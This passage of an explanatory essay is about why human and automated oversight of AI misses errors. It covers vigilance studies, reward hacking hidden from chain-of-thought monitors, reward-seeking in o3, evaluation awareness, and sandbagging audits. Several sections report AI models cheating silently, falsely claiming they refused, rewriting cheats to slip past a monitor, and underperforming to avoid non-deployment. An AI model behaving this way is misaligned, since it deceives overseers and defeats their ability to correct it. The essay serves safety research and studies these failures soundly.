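Bainbridge thought checking a computer's decisions was harder still. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't verify those decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Operators also lose skills they don't use, so they are out of practice when they have to step in. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

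*Ironies of Automation* is mainly an argument and does not measure how much detection falls as a system gets more reliable. Psychologists who study visual search have measured something similar.

### Why people miss rare things

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in simulated baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The participants could look at each image for as long as they liked, so a time limit did not cause the difference. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect* and have since found it in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer.

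At those rates, people who look at 10,000 images would miss 350 targets when targets are common and 30 when they are rare. The low-prevalence effect makes the improvement look larger than it is, because the number of targets found falls 66-fold while the true number falls 50-fold, but the effect is far too small to reverse the improvement.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The rarity of targets had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell them from other items, but it made people much more reluctant to say a target was present. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ reliably from novices.

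This reluctance can be rational. Suppose a reviewer sees something suspicious in an AI system's work, and let *p* be the share of outputs that contain an error. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, the reviewer should report an error only if the suspicious sign is at least this many times likelier in a wrong output than in a correct one:

> ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

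If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for flagging an output should be 1 when half of the outputs are wrong and 99 when 1% are. A reviewer who raises the threshold this way makes fewer mistakes overall but misses a larger share of the errors. If a missed error is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at a 1% error rate should return to 1. Raising the threshold when errors are rarer therefore works well for ordinary errors but badly for catastrophic ones, unless reviewers account for how much worse it is to miss them.

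Caruso and colleagues also give reasons to think that laboratory studies exaggerate the effect. It was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which seldom happens at work. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that some studies with weak results were never published. More than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

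Evidence from real workplaces is rarer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Only about 1% of the mammograms read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test cases. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 test cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six. The radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study, so the rarity of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings.

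People also seem more likely to miss the kinds of target that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

This difference is big enough to produce the pattern in the table. Suppose one type of AI error falls from 1% of outputs to 0.15%, and reviewers miss errors at the same rates as the players did. Out of 100,000 outputs, they would miss 80 of the 1,000 errors before the improvement and about 110 of the 150 errors after it. However, the game compared different items, and players had less practice recognizing the rarest ones. A reviewer who already knows a type of error well might still recognize it after it becomes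 rare.

Reviewers may miss some errors simply because their attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to such lapses. If they are right, shorter shifts may help more than telling reviewers how serious a missed error would be.

### Checking an AI's suggestions

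The visual search studies vary how often a target appears, but for AI it is more relevant to vary how often the AI is wrong. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) did this in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, using a task in which people look for a letter T among similar shapes. They told participants that an AI model had drawn a box around each T it found, but the researchers had placed the boxes themselves, which let them set the model's accuracy anywhere from 50% to 95%.

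Participants did better overall when the model was more accurate, so fewer mistakes got through. But they were worse at catching one kind of mistake, a box around a shape that was not a T, even though they only had to look inside the box. Nearly everyone caught these mistakes when the model was often wrong, but significantly fewer did when it was right 95% of the time.

That comparison is based on little data, since each participant with the 95% model saw only two such mistakes in 120 images. A larger follow-up with 587 people tested accuracies from 70% to 90% and found a similar downward trend that was not statistically significant.

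A clearer effect appeared when the model failed to mark a T. Participants found fewer than 70% of these Ts at every level of model accuracy, while people who worked without the model found about 74% of all Ts. Participants seem to have searched less thoroughly because they expected the model to mark the target. Among participants using the 50% accurate model, those who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who judged its accuracy correctly.

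Searching for one letter is simpler than reviewing a contract or a program. The participants also had to look at every image. At work, people can stop checking altogether, and detection can then fall much further than in any of these experiments.

### Supervising coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that more experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, are more likely to let it act without approving each step. By default the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%.

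This looks like the complacency that Bainbridge predicted, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise the agent. A new user who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong.

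The interruptions are good evidence that experienced users still pay attention, but weaker evidence that they catch as many errors as before. In 32% of a sample of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Other interruptions had nothing to do with errors, for example when the agent was slow or the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more intervention. The study did not measure what share of the agent's errors users caught by either method.

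The increase in automatic approval also has more than one possible explanation. Some of it may come from users changing a default setting they never liked, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

Approving every step is not necessarily safer, because a user who approves 200 requests without reading them provides less protection than one who watches the agent and stops it twice. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes a rival coding agent, wrote in 2026 that people stop reading approval requests carefully after seeing enough of them. They were announcing a feature that reduces the number of requests, and they gave no figures, but the claim fits the research on vigilance.

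Users who watch an agent and interrupt it after a mistake can help only if the damage can still be undone. Anthropic also examined about a million actions that agents took through its public API, and judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One likely reason for the drop is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes marked human involvement where there was none.

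Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The most natural explanation is that the agent got better and needed less help, but less attentive staff would also intervene less. Claude also judged whether each session had succeeded, so the measured success rate could include sessions with errors that Claude shares or overlooks.

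Software is also unusually easy to check, because programmers can run it. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. Users in those fields may be slower to stop approving each step, but if they do, they will have fewer ways to discover the errors they missed.

### Wrong answers that look right

Even an alert reviewer may miss an error that looks like good work. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared earlier language models with larger ones that had more training in following instructions. The earlier models often avoided questions, while the larger ones answered more questions correctly but also gave plausible wrong answers much more often. According to a summary titled *Scaled-up Instructable Model Become Less Reliable*, these included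 errors on difficult questions that human supervisors frequently overlooked.

When a model declines to answer, the user knows that an answer is missing. Suppose an old model declines 100 hard questions, and a new one answers all of them, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. The new model is more useful, and it scores better if refusals count as failures. But the user now has 40 wrong answers instead of none, and may believe many of them. According to AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concluded that people trust the models too much to be relied on to correct the models' errors.

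Training can also make errors more convincing. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second rates highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, this process rewards the first model for sounding right even when it is wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens when no one intends it. In one experiment, a model answered two-option questions about a long passage and argued for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was right, and earned more for correct judgments. In another, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on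 their own tests.

Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. To see how convincing the errors were, Wen and colleagues looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Wrong answers to questions about a passage | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, when training used ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
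| Accepted, when training used general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |

For the programs, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 18.3 percentage points.

In the table's first row, the share of wrong answers that evaluators rejected fell from 59% to about 35%. An error rate based on their judgments would therefore have fallen by about 40% on these questions, even though the model got them all wrong both times. Across all questions, the same evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than expected from random guessing.

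The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but false. Their faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model only for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a trial run typically wrote only two or three simple tests. The reward matched human judgments almost as closely as two people's judgments matched each other, so it was a fair imitation of hurried human approval, though one could object that it strongly encourages programs with hidden faults.

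The models in this study were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had limited time. People without time limits had established the right answers to the passage questions, so careful readers could find the errors. Training that rewards correctness more directly, for instance with a full set of tests, would also make programs that only look right less likely.

We know less about how convincing the errors of today's much larger models are, and the recent evidence is mostly individual cases. Anthropic found that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes reported steps they had not carried out. In Khurdi's tests, a Llama model often made a forbidden change to a database and said that it had refused. Anyone who relied on the model's account would have missed these failures, but checking the database or the record of actions would have exposed them. These cases show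 that convincing errors still occur, but not whether they have become a larger share of all errors.

### Ways to catch more errors

Psychologists have had trouble reducing the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists attempts that failed, including making people wait before they answer, filming them while they search, and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Having a second person search the same images reduced the effect in some studies but not in others.

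Adding targets on purpose is one method that has worked. Becker and colleagues gave 102 students a search task in which 10% of images contained a target. When they added 50 images with known targets and told the students after each one whether they had found it, the students found more of the real targets and raised hardly any more false alarms. Airports similarly project fictitious weapons into scans of real bags.

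A company could plant known errors in the AI work that its staff review. If one output in 1,000 contains a real error, adding about 52 outputs with planted errors to every 1,000 would raise the share with errors to about 5%. Staff would have only about 5% more work, and the results would help estimate how many real errors they miss. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers immediately that an error was planted, as airports do with fictitious weapons, should reduce that problem.

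Planted errors are less promising for catching unfamiliar failures. In a second experiment by Becker and colleagues, people looked for two different letters, and planting targets mainly helped them find the letter that was planted more often. A company that plants wrong invoice amounts may get better at finding wrong amounts but not at finding a new kind of fraud. Planting errors also doesn't always work better than other methods. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

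Rewards can help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards than when all earned the same. This fits the formula for the reviewer's threshold, since a larger reward for finding an error means the reviewer loses more by missing it.

AI can also help people see what they would otherwise miss. In *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery* (2024), people marked an anatomical structure on surgical images, first alone and then with an AI model's help. With help, the area they wrongly left out fell from 20.7% to 17.0% on average, and the area they wrongly included fell from 24.6% to 19.8%. The area left out fell most for medical students, from 28.2% to 17.3%, and only from 18.1% to 17.4% for experts. But these people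 were looking for anatomy, and reviewing the work of another AI system may be harder.

Reviewers also have to act on correct warnings. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined 45 cancers that a human second reader had missed. The first reader had also missed 32 of them. An AI system had correctly marked the other 13, but the second reader dismissed the marks. Better AI could reduce the 32 joint misses, but catching the other 13 cancers required the second reader to act on the AI's marks.

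Reviewers can also err by accepting whatever an AI system suggests. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) found that people warned about possible mistakes were less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. The participants were not medical experts and the medical task was simulated, so it is uncertain how well a warning would work on professionals who have seen the system get thousands of cases right.

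## Training that removes the visible sign of a problem

Developers train each new version of a model against the misbehavior they have found, but this training doesn't penalize errors that nobody notices and may even reward them. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, training a model on approval from hurried human reviewers made its wrong answers more convincing. Similarly, when developers train a model to stop cheating, the observed rate of cheating may fall because the model cheats less, because its cheating has become harder to see, or both.

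### What a penalty selects for

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a program called a *grader* scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Suppose that on some hard tasks a model works honestly 60% of the time, cheats in ways the grader notices 30% of the time, and cheats in ways it doesn't notice 10% of the time. A noticed cheat scores 0 and an unnoticed one scores 1. Honest work succeeds half the time, so it scores 0.5 on average. If each round of training changes the share of each behavior in proportion to its score, the result is:

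| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 60% | 75% | 60% | 43% |
| **Cheating the grader notices** | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cheating the grader doesn't notice | 10% | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| All cheating | 40% | 25% | 40% | 57% |

The first round reduces total cheating from 40% to 25%. By the third round, the model cheats more than it did at the start, even though the observed rate has stayed at zero since the first round.

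This depends on unnoticed cheating scoring better than honest work. If the tasks were easy enough for honest work to score 1 as well, the first round would leave 86% honest work and 14% unnoticed cheating, and later rounds would keep that split, so the penalty would permanently cut cheating by almost two-thirds. If the model had never cheated unnoticed, the penalty would have removed all of its cheating. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks where honest work often fails and the model already cheats unnoticed some of the time.

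Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a general version of this calculation and found that it was the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that is visible in a model's output, one step of training changes the trait's average level by:

> covariance of *ω* and *s*

Here *s* measures how strongly an output shows the trait, and *ω* is the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. In the first round of the example, unnoticed cheats have *s* = 1 and *ω* = 2.5, and everything else has *s* = 0. The covariance is 0.1 × 2.5 − 0.1 = 0.15, which is the rise from 10% to 25%. A trait can spread even if the grader never rewards it directly, as long as it tends to occur in outputs that score well.

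Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model with half a billion parameters. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with another person's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. If 90% of suggestions are right, a model that always follows them has an error rate of only 10%, so the habit could be mistaken for skill until the suggestions were wrong. The equation closely matched how the habit grew. Larger models can do this arithmetic without help, so they might have less use for the suggestions.

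### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers use other models to monitor this text, because a model that is about to cheat often writes that it will. If developers penalize reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can score better by no longer mentioning it, without cheating less.

Google observed this in a small training run, not part of any production model, that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose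 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of cheats rose by the same 26% as those features, then for every 100 cheats at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cheats | 100 | 126 | 26% more |
| Cheats mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | 10% fewer |
| Cheats not mentioned | 11 | 46 | 4 times as many |

Cheating rose, but a monitor that counted telltale words would have shown it falling by more than half, and one that caught every cheat the model mentioned would have shown a fall of about 10%.

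In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model used words related to cheating about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in such words, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra cheating, because models can learn to cheat in ordinary training whenever cheating is rewarded. At the end of the penalized run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its cheats, so a monitor that read the reasoning would still have been useful.

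Researchers had expected this problem. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI wrote about monitoring the reasoning of models that often stated their intention to cheat on programming tasks, and warned that training could lead models to obscure their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cited that work and cautioned that training directly on a model's reasoning might make it a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions. Google's figures show how large the effect can be in one small run.

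Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the program that assigned rewards. The error was limited to three kinds of task, including office work and the use of graphical interfaces. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but considers it plausible that it made Mythos Preview somewhat better at keeping secrets. In one test of whether a model can carry out a side task without revealing it, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of cases with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models.

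### Why developers leave the reasoning alone

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accidental run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from several competing AI companies, explain why this written reasoning is useful. Current models need it as working memory on hard tasks, so some of the reasoning behind a complicated plan has to appear there. If training rewards only the final result, the model also has little incentive to make its reasoning look good, so the reasoning may reveal intentions that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers.

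Training can make a model's reasoning less revealing even without penalizing the reasoning directly. The same weights help produce both the reasoning and the answer, so teaching a model to write answers that look good may also teach it to write reasoning that looks good. Developers can also cause this problem by fixing the flawed training tasks that a monitor finds. If they fix every task on which a model openly plans to cheat, but miss those on which it cheats silently, later models will get relatively more practice at cheating silently. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing users the reasoning because companies might then feel they had to train it to look harmless.

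Korbak and colleagues say training the reasoning directly might make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to check. They think a developer could justify making monitoring slightly less useful if alignment improved dramatically. Nobody has shown that this training can improve alignment that much while weakening monitoring so little, and the model in Google's run appeared to cheat more after the penalty.

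Avoiding direct training on a model's reasoning has not been enough to keep that reasoning easy to monitor. TNW (2026) reported that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI calls this problem an open research priority. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist.

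### Learning what the grader wants

A model could avoid penalties without concealing any particular act if it learned to infer what its grader rewards. A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that shares its developers' aims behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. *Reward-seeking* is a tendency to follow what the grader seems to reward when that differs from what the developers intended. This strategy may earn reward across many kinds of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, predicts that more varied training will favor such general strategies if the amount of computing stays the same.

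Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one thing and the developer's leadership wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy then does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking.

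They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Earlier version | Later version |
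|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |

Broken promises fell by more than half in the first row, so an auditor who saw only that row would conclude that training had made the model more honest. In the second row, where the model believed the grader cared only about finishing, broken promises more than doubled. The documents about finishing the task did not create the problem, because the later version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

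They also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, to see whether the pattern was specific to honesty. Across four versions of o3, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the model's choices changed much less over training.

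This evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or the developer, and it mostly identified which of the three each model had been trained to please. The method also detected a large change in a model that Redwood Research had trained on tasks that rewarded cheating. On one set of programming tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted the model's choices by an average of 33 percentage points before that training and 86 after it.

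Reward-seeking could make safety training less effective, because a model may learn only that graders dislike a behavior in certain situations. In September 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training against *scheming*, in which a model covertly works against what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues, several of whom worked on that study, report that the training carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They call this preliminary support for their worry about reward-seeking. The result does not show that the training only taught the model to recognize a test, because training that carries over less well can still reduce misbehavior.

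*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that deception could persist through safety training. The researchers had deliberately trained their models to deceive, whereas o3 came to favor its grader without anyone intending it.

### Telling improvement from concealment

Karnofsky's two employees could not settle their argument with the chart of falling incidents, because training had targeted the same kind of incident that the chart counted. A measure that was never used in training would help them. If cheating falls by a similar amount on both measures, the model has probably improved, but if it falls only on the measure used in training, the model may have learned to satisfy that measure.

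*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) shows the second pattern on two sets of reasoning tasks. The models' accuracy rose sharply on the training tasks but stagnated or fluctuated on separate tests. Models can exploit a flaw in the grader and still write plausible reasoning, so comparing accuracy on the two can reveal a problem that reading the reasoning would miss. In Google's run, features of the solutions served a similar purpose, revealing more cheating while the reasoning mentioned it less.

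Anthropic tries to keep such measures separate from training. It does not train its models directly against its alignment audits or the monitors it uses during training and in real use. When one of these reveals a subtle problem, the company looks for the cause, builds a small test that reproduces the problem, and uses that test to compare remedies. The training data for the remedy comes from situations different from both those in the test and those where the problem was first found.

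Anthropic's tests of its training monitor suggest why this separation matters. The monitor flagged about 90% of a set of known cheats often enough to count them as a severe issue. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite records of cheats that the monitor reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. A single attempt never brought a cheat below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model brought about 40% of them below it. Training directly against a monitor could involve far more attempts.

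A separate measure can still lose its value if developers use it to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model that all misbehave 5% of the time, and tests each version 200 times. Each should fail about ten tests, but by chance the best-scoring version will typically fail only five or six. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, it will appear almost twice as safe as it is. Testing the chosen version again would correct the figure. Anthropic acknowledges that evidence from its monitors influences training indirectly, even though the company does not train against them.

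Developers can also design training so that the model gains less reward by concealing misbehavior. After early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless actions inside Anthropic, the company added training tasks that penalized such actions. These tasks rewarded the model only for avoiding the bad behavior, not for finishing the work. In the worked example, unnoticed cheating spreads because it scores better than honest work, and this design removes much of that advantage. In some of the tasks, the misbehavior had already happened when the model took over, and the model learned to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse.

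Anthropic did not imitate in training the internal work where it had first seen the problem, so if later versions behaved better in that work, they had learned something that carried over outside training. The final version showed no clear concealment, which is encouraging, but concealment had already been so rare that it would be easy to miss.

Most training of this kind probably reduces misbehavior. Honest work is often the easiest way to earn a reward, especially as models become able to solve harder problems, and many forms of misbehavior are hard to hide. Leike's results and the tests of newer Claude models after the four intrusions suggest real improvement. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

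A low score can easily mislead, as it can with one of these models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished outside benchmark designed to tempt models into cheating. It cheated on about 10% of runs on average, versus about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. In a separate test, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs and its predecessor did so in 57%. But Fable 5.2's rate fell much further when the prompt mentioned that it was in a benchmark.

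At first peralice thought that the benchmark's graders had wrongly flagged honest solutions, because the model's descriptions of its work seemed innocent. But the descriptions gave different numbers from the code, which hid what the solutions did. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from another benchmark, whose flaws were not a deliberate trap. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively concluded that the model lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that the large improvement was limited to certain recognizable kinds of cheating.

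## Models that behave differently when tested

When peralice compared how often Claude Fable 5.2 and its predecessor cheated, the prompt in some runs included an extra sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior.

| Share of runs with cheating | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| **Change between models** | 1.7 times lower | 7.6 times lower |

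An auditor who used only the version with the sentence would think cheating had fallen more than sevenfold, but without the sentence it fell by 40%. The figures come from one hand-picked task, which was a fairly obvious trap even without the sentence.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, and it may also hide what it can do. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test, by a model or its developer.

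### Where each effect enters the risk formula

The rate of catastrophic failures per task is the rate of all failures multiplied by the share of them that are catastrophic, so the risk formula becomes:

> expected catastrophic failures = tasks done × failures per task × share of failures that are catastrophic

Good behavior that appears only in tests makes a model's failure rate look lower than it is. Sandbagging makes people underestimate the share of failures that could be catastrophic, because a model that seems unable to write a working cyberattack also seems unable to do much damage with one. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so sandbagging can also lead them to give the model too much access.

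A model that behaves better when tested lowers its error rate on the test, while one that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, raises it. Suppose a model could solve 70 of 100 hacking problems but deliberately solves only 30. Its error rate is then 70% instead of 30%. A developer would be wrong to find that high error rate reassuring. If the next version stops sandbagging, its error rate will fall and it will look more dangerous, although its abilities haven't changed.

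Good behavior under test does lower the measured error rate. Let *m* be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it thinks its work is real, and *a* the share of tests it recognizes. If it never misbehaves in a test it recognizes, then:

> measured rate of misbehavior = (1 − *a*) × *m*

If two versions of a model misbehave in 1% of real tasks but never in tests they recognize, the measured rate depends on how many tests they recognize. It falls from 0.8% to 0.2% if the first version recognizes 20% of tests and the second recognizes 80%, even though behavior in real tasks hasn't improved. But a model has to recognize most tests to hide most of its misbehavior. If it recognizes 30%, the measured rate is still 70% of the true rate. These figures assume that the model is no better at recognizing the tests in which it would otherwise misbehave than it is at recognizing other tests.

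### Models told to do badly

Most evidence of sandbagging comes from models instructed or trained to do it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes an influential 2024 experiment by van der Weij and colleagues. They prompted a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers to questions it answered correctly under other instructions.

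In the second, Apollo Research gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the questions right. The model did worse than without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Nobody had told it to give wrong answers, but the prompt supplied a goal and a reason to deliberately underperform. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how often a model would do this without being given a motive.

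More capable models seem better at sandbagging on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which researchers measured models' scores on a general knowledge exam, then told the models to aim for a particular accuracy. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to these prompts. They were obeying rather than scheming, but a developer who wanted to avoid costly safeguards could exploit this.

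Clinical psychologists have a test to detect patients who fake memory loss, and researchers have tried it on AI. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 10 or fewer is about 1 in 7,000, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tend to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer. A model that always chooses the second option scores about 25%, the same as one that knows nothing. Favoring certain positions is itself a clue that a model is underperforming deliberately, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns that a sophisticated model could imitate a weaker model's score and spread of answers.

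### The auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute, with the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could catch a model built to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) and three that were honest. The blue team had to work out which were which, and had one small model it knew was honest for comparison.

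The red team made its sandbaggers by *password-locking* them, which means training them to do badly unless a password appears in the prompt. The red team could then use the password to prove that the models still had the ability. The password for a model called Cedar was a meaningless string. Another model, Oak, showed its full hacking skill only when a list of tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

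The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then 80 more in which it could. For each model, it estimated the chance of sandbagging:

| Model | What the red team had made | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cedar** | Sandbagger on many tests, imitating a much smaller model | 25% | 96% |
| **Oak** | Sandbagger on hacking problems only | 93% | 49% |
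| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

To be right about a model, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger and at 50% or less for an honest model. It got one of the five models right at first and two at the end, worse than random guessing. After the first phase, it announced that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The scoring rule probably led the team to exaggerate its confidence, but that doesn't explain why it suspected every honest model.

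Reading the models' work helped little. The red team had trained Cedar to copy the answers of a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. An AI agent that examined Baobab's work took the model's score of 49.9% as a sign that it was aiming for a plausible 50%.

The blue team also tried to elicit hidden ability with different prompts, some deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Models that were not sandbagging often improved as much as those that were, and the team never found a principled way to tell whether an improvement was a sign of sandbagging.

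*Probes*, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it works), did better. Probes trained to recognize dishonest statements gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict.

Training a model on a single correct solution to a problem from the test worked best, and removed the sandbagging from both models. It exposed Cedar during the game, but the blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking problems. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, although the password raised it by only 13. The training sometimes improved honest models too, and raised Baobab's score on hard science questions by 10 points. An improvement after training is therefore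 weak evidence of sandbagging, and its size may overstate how much ability the model was hiding.

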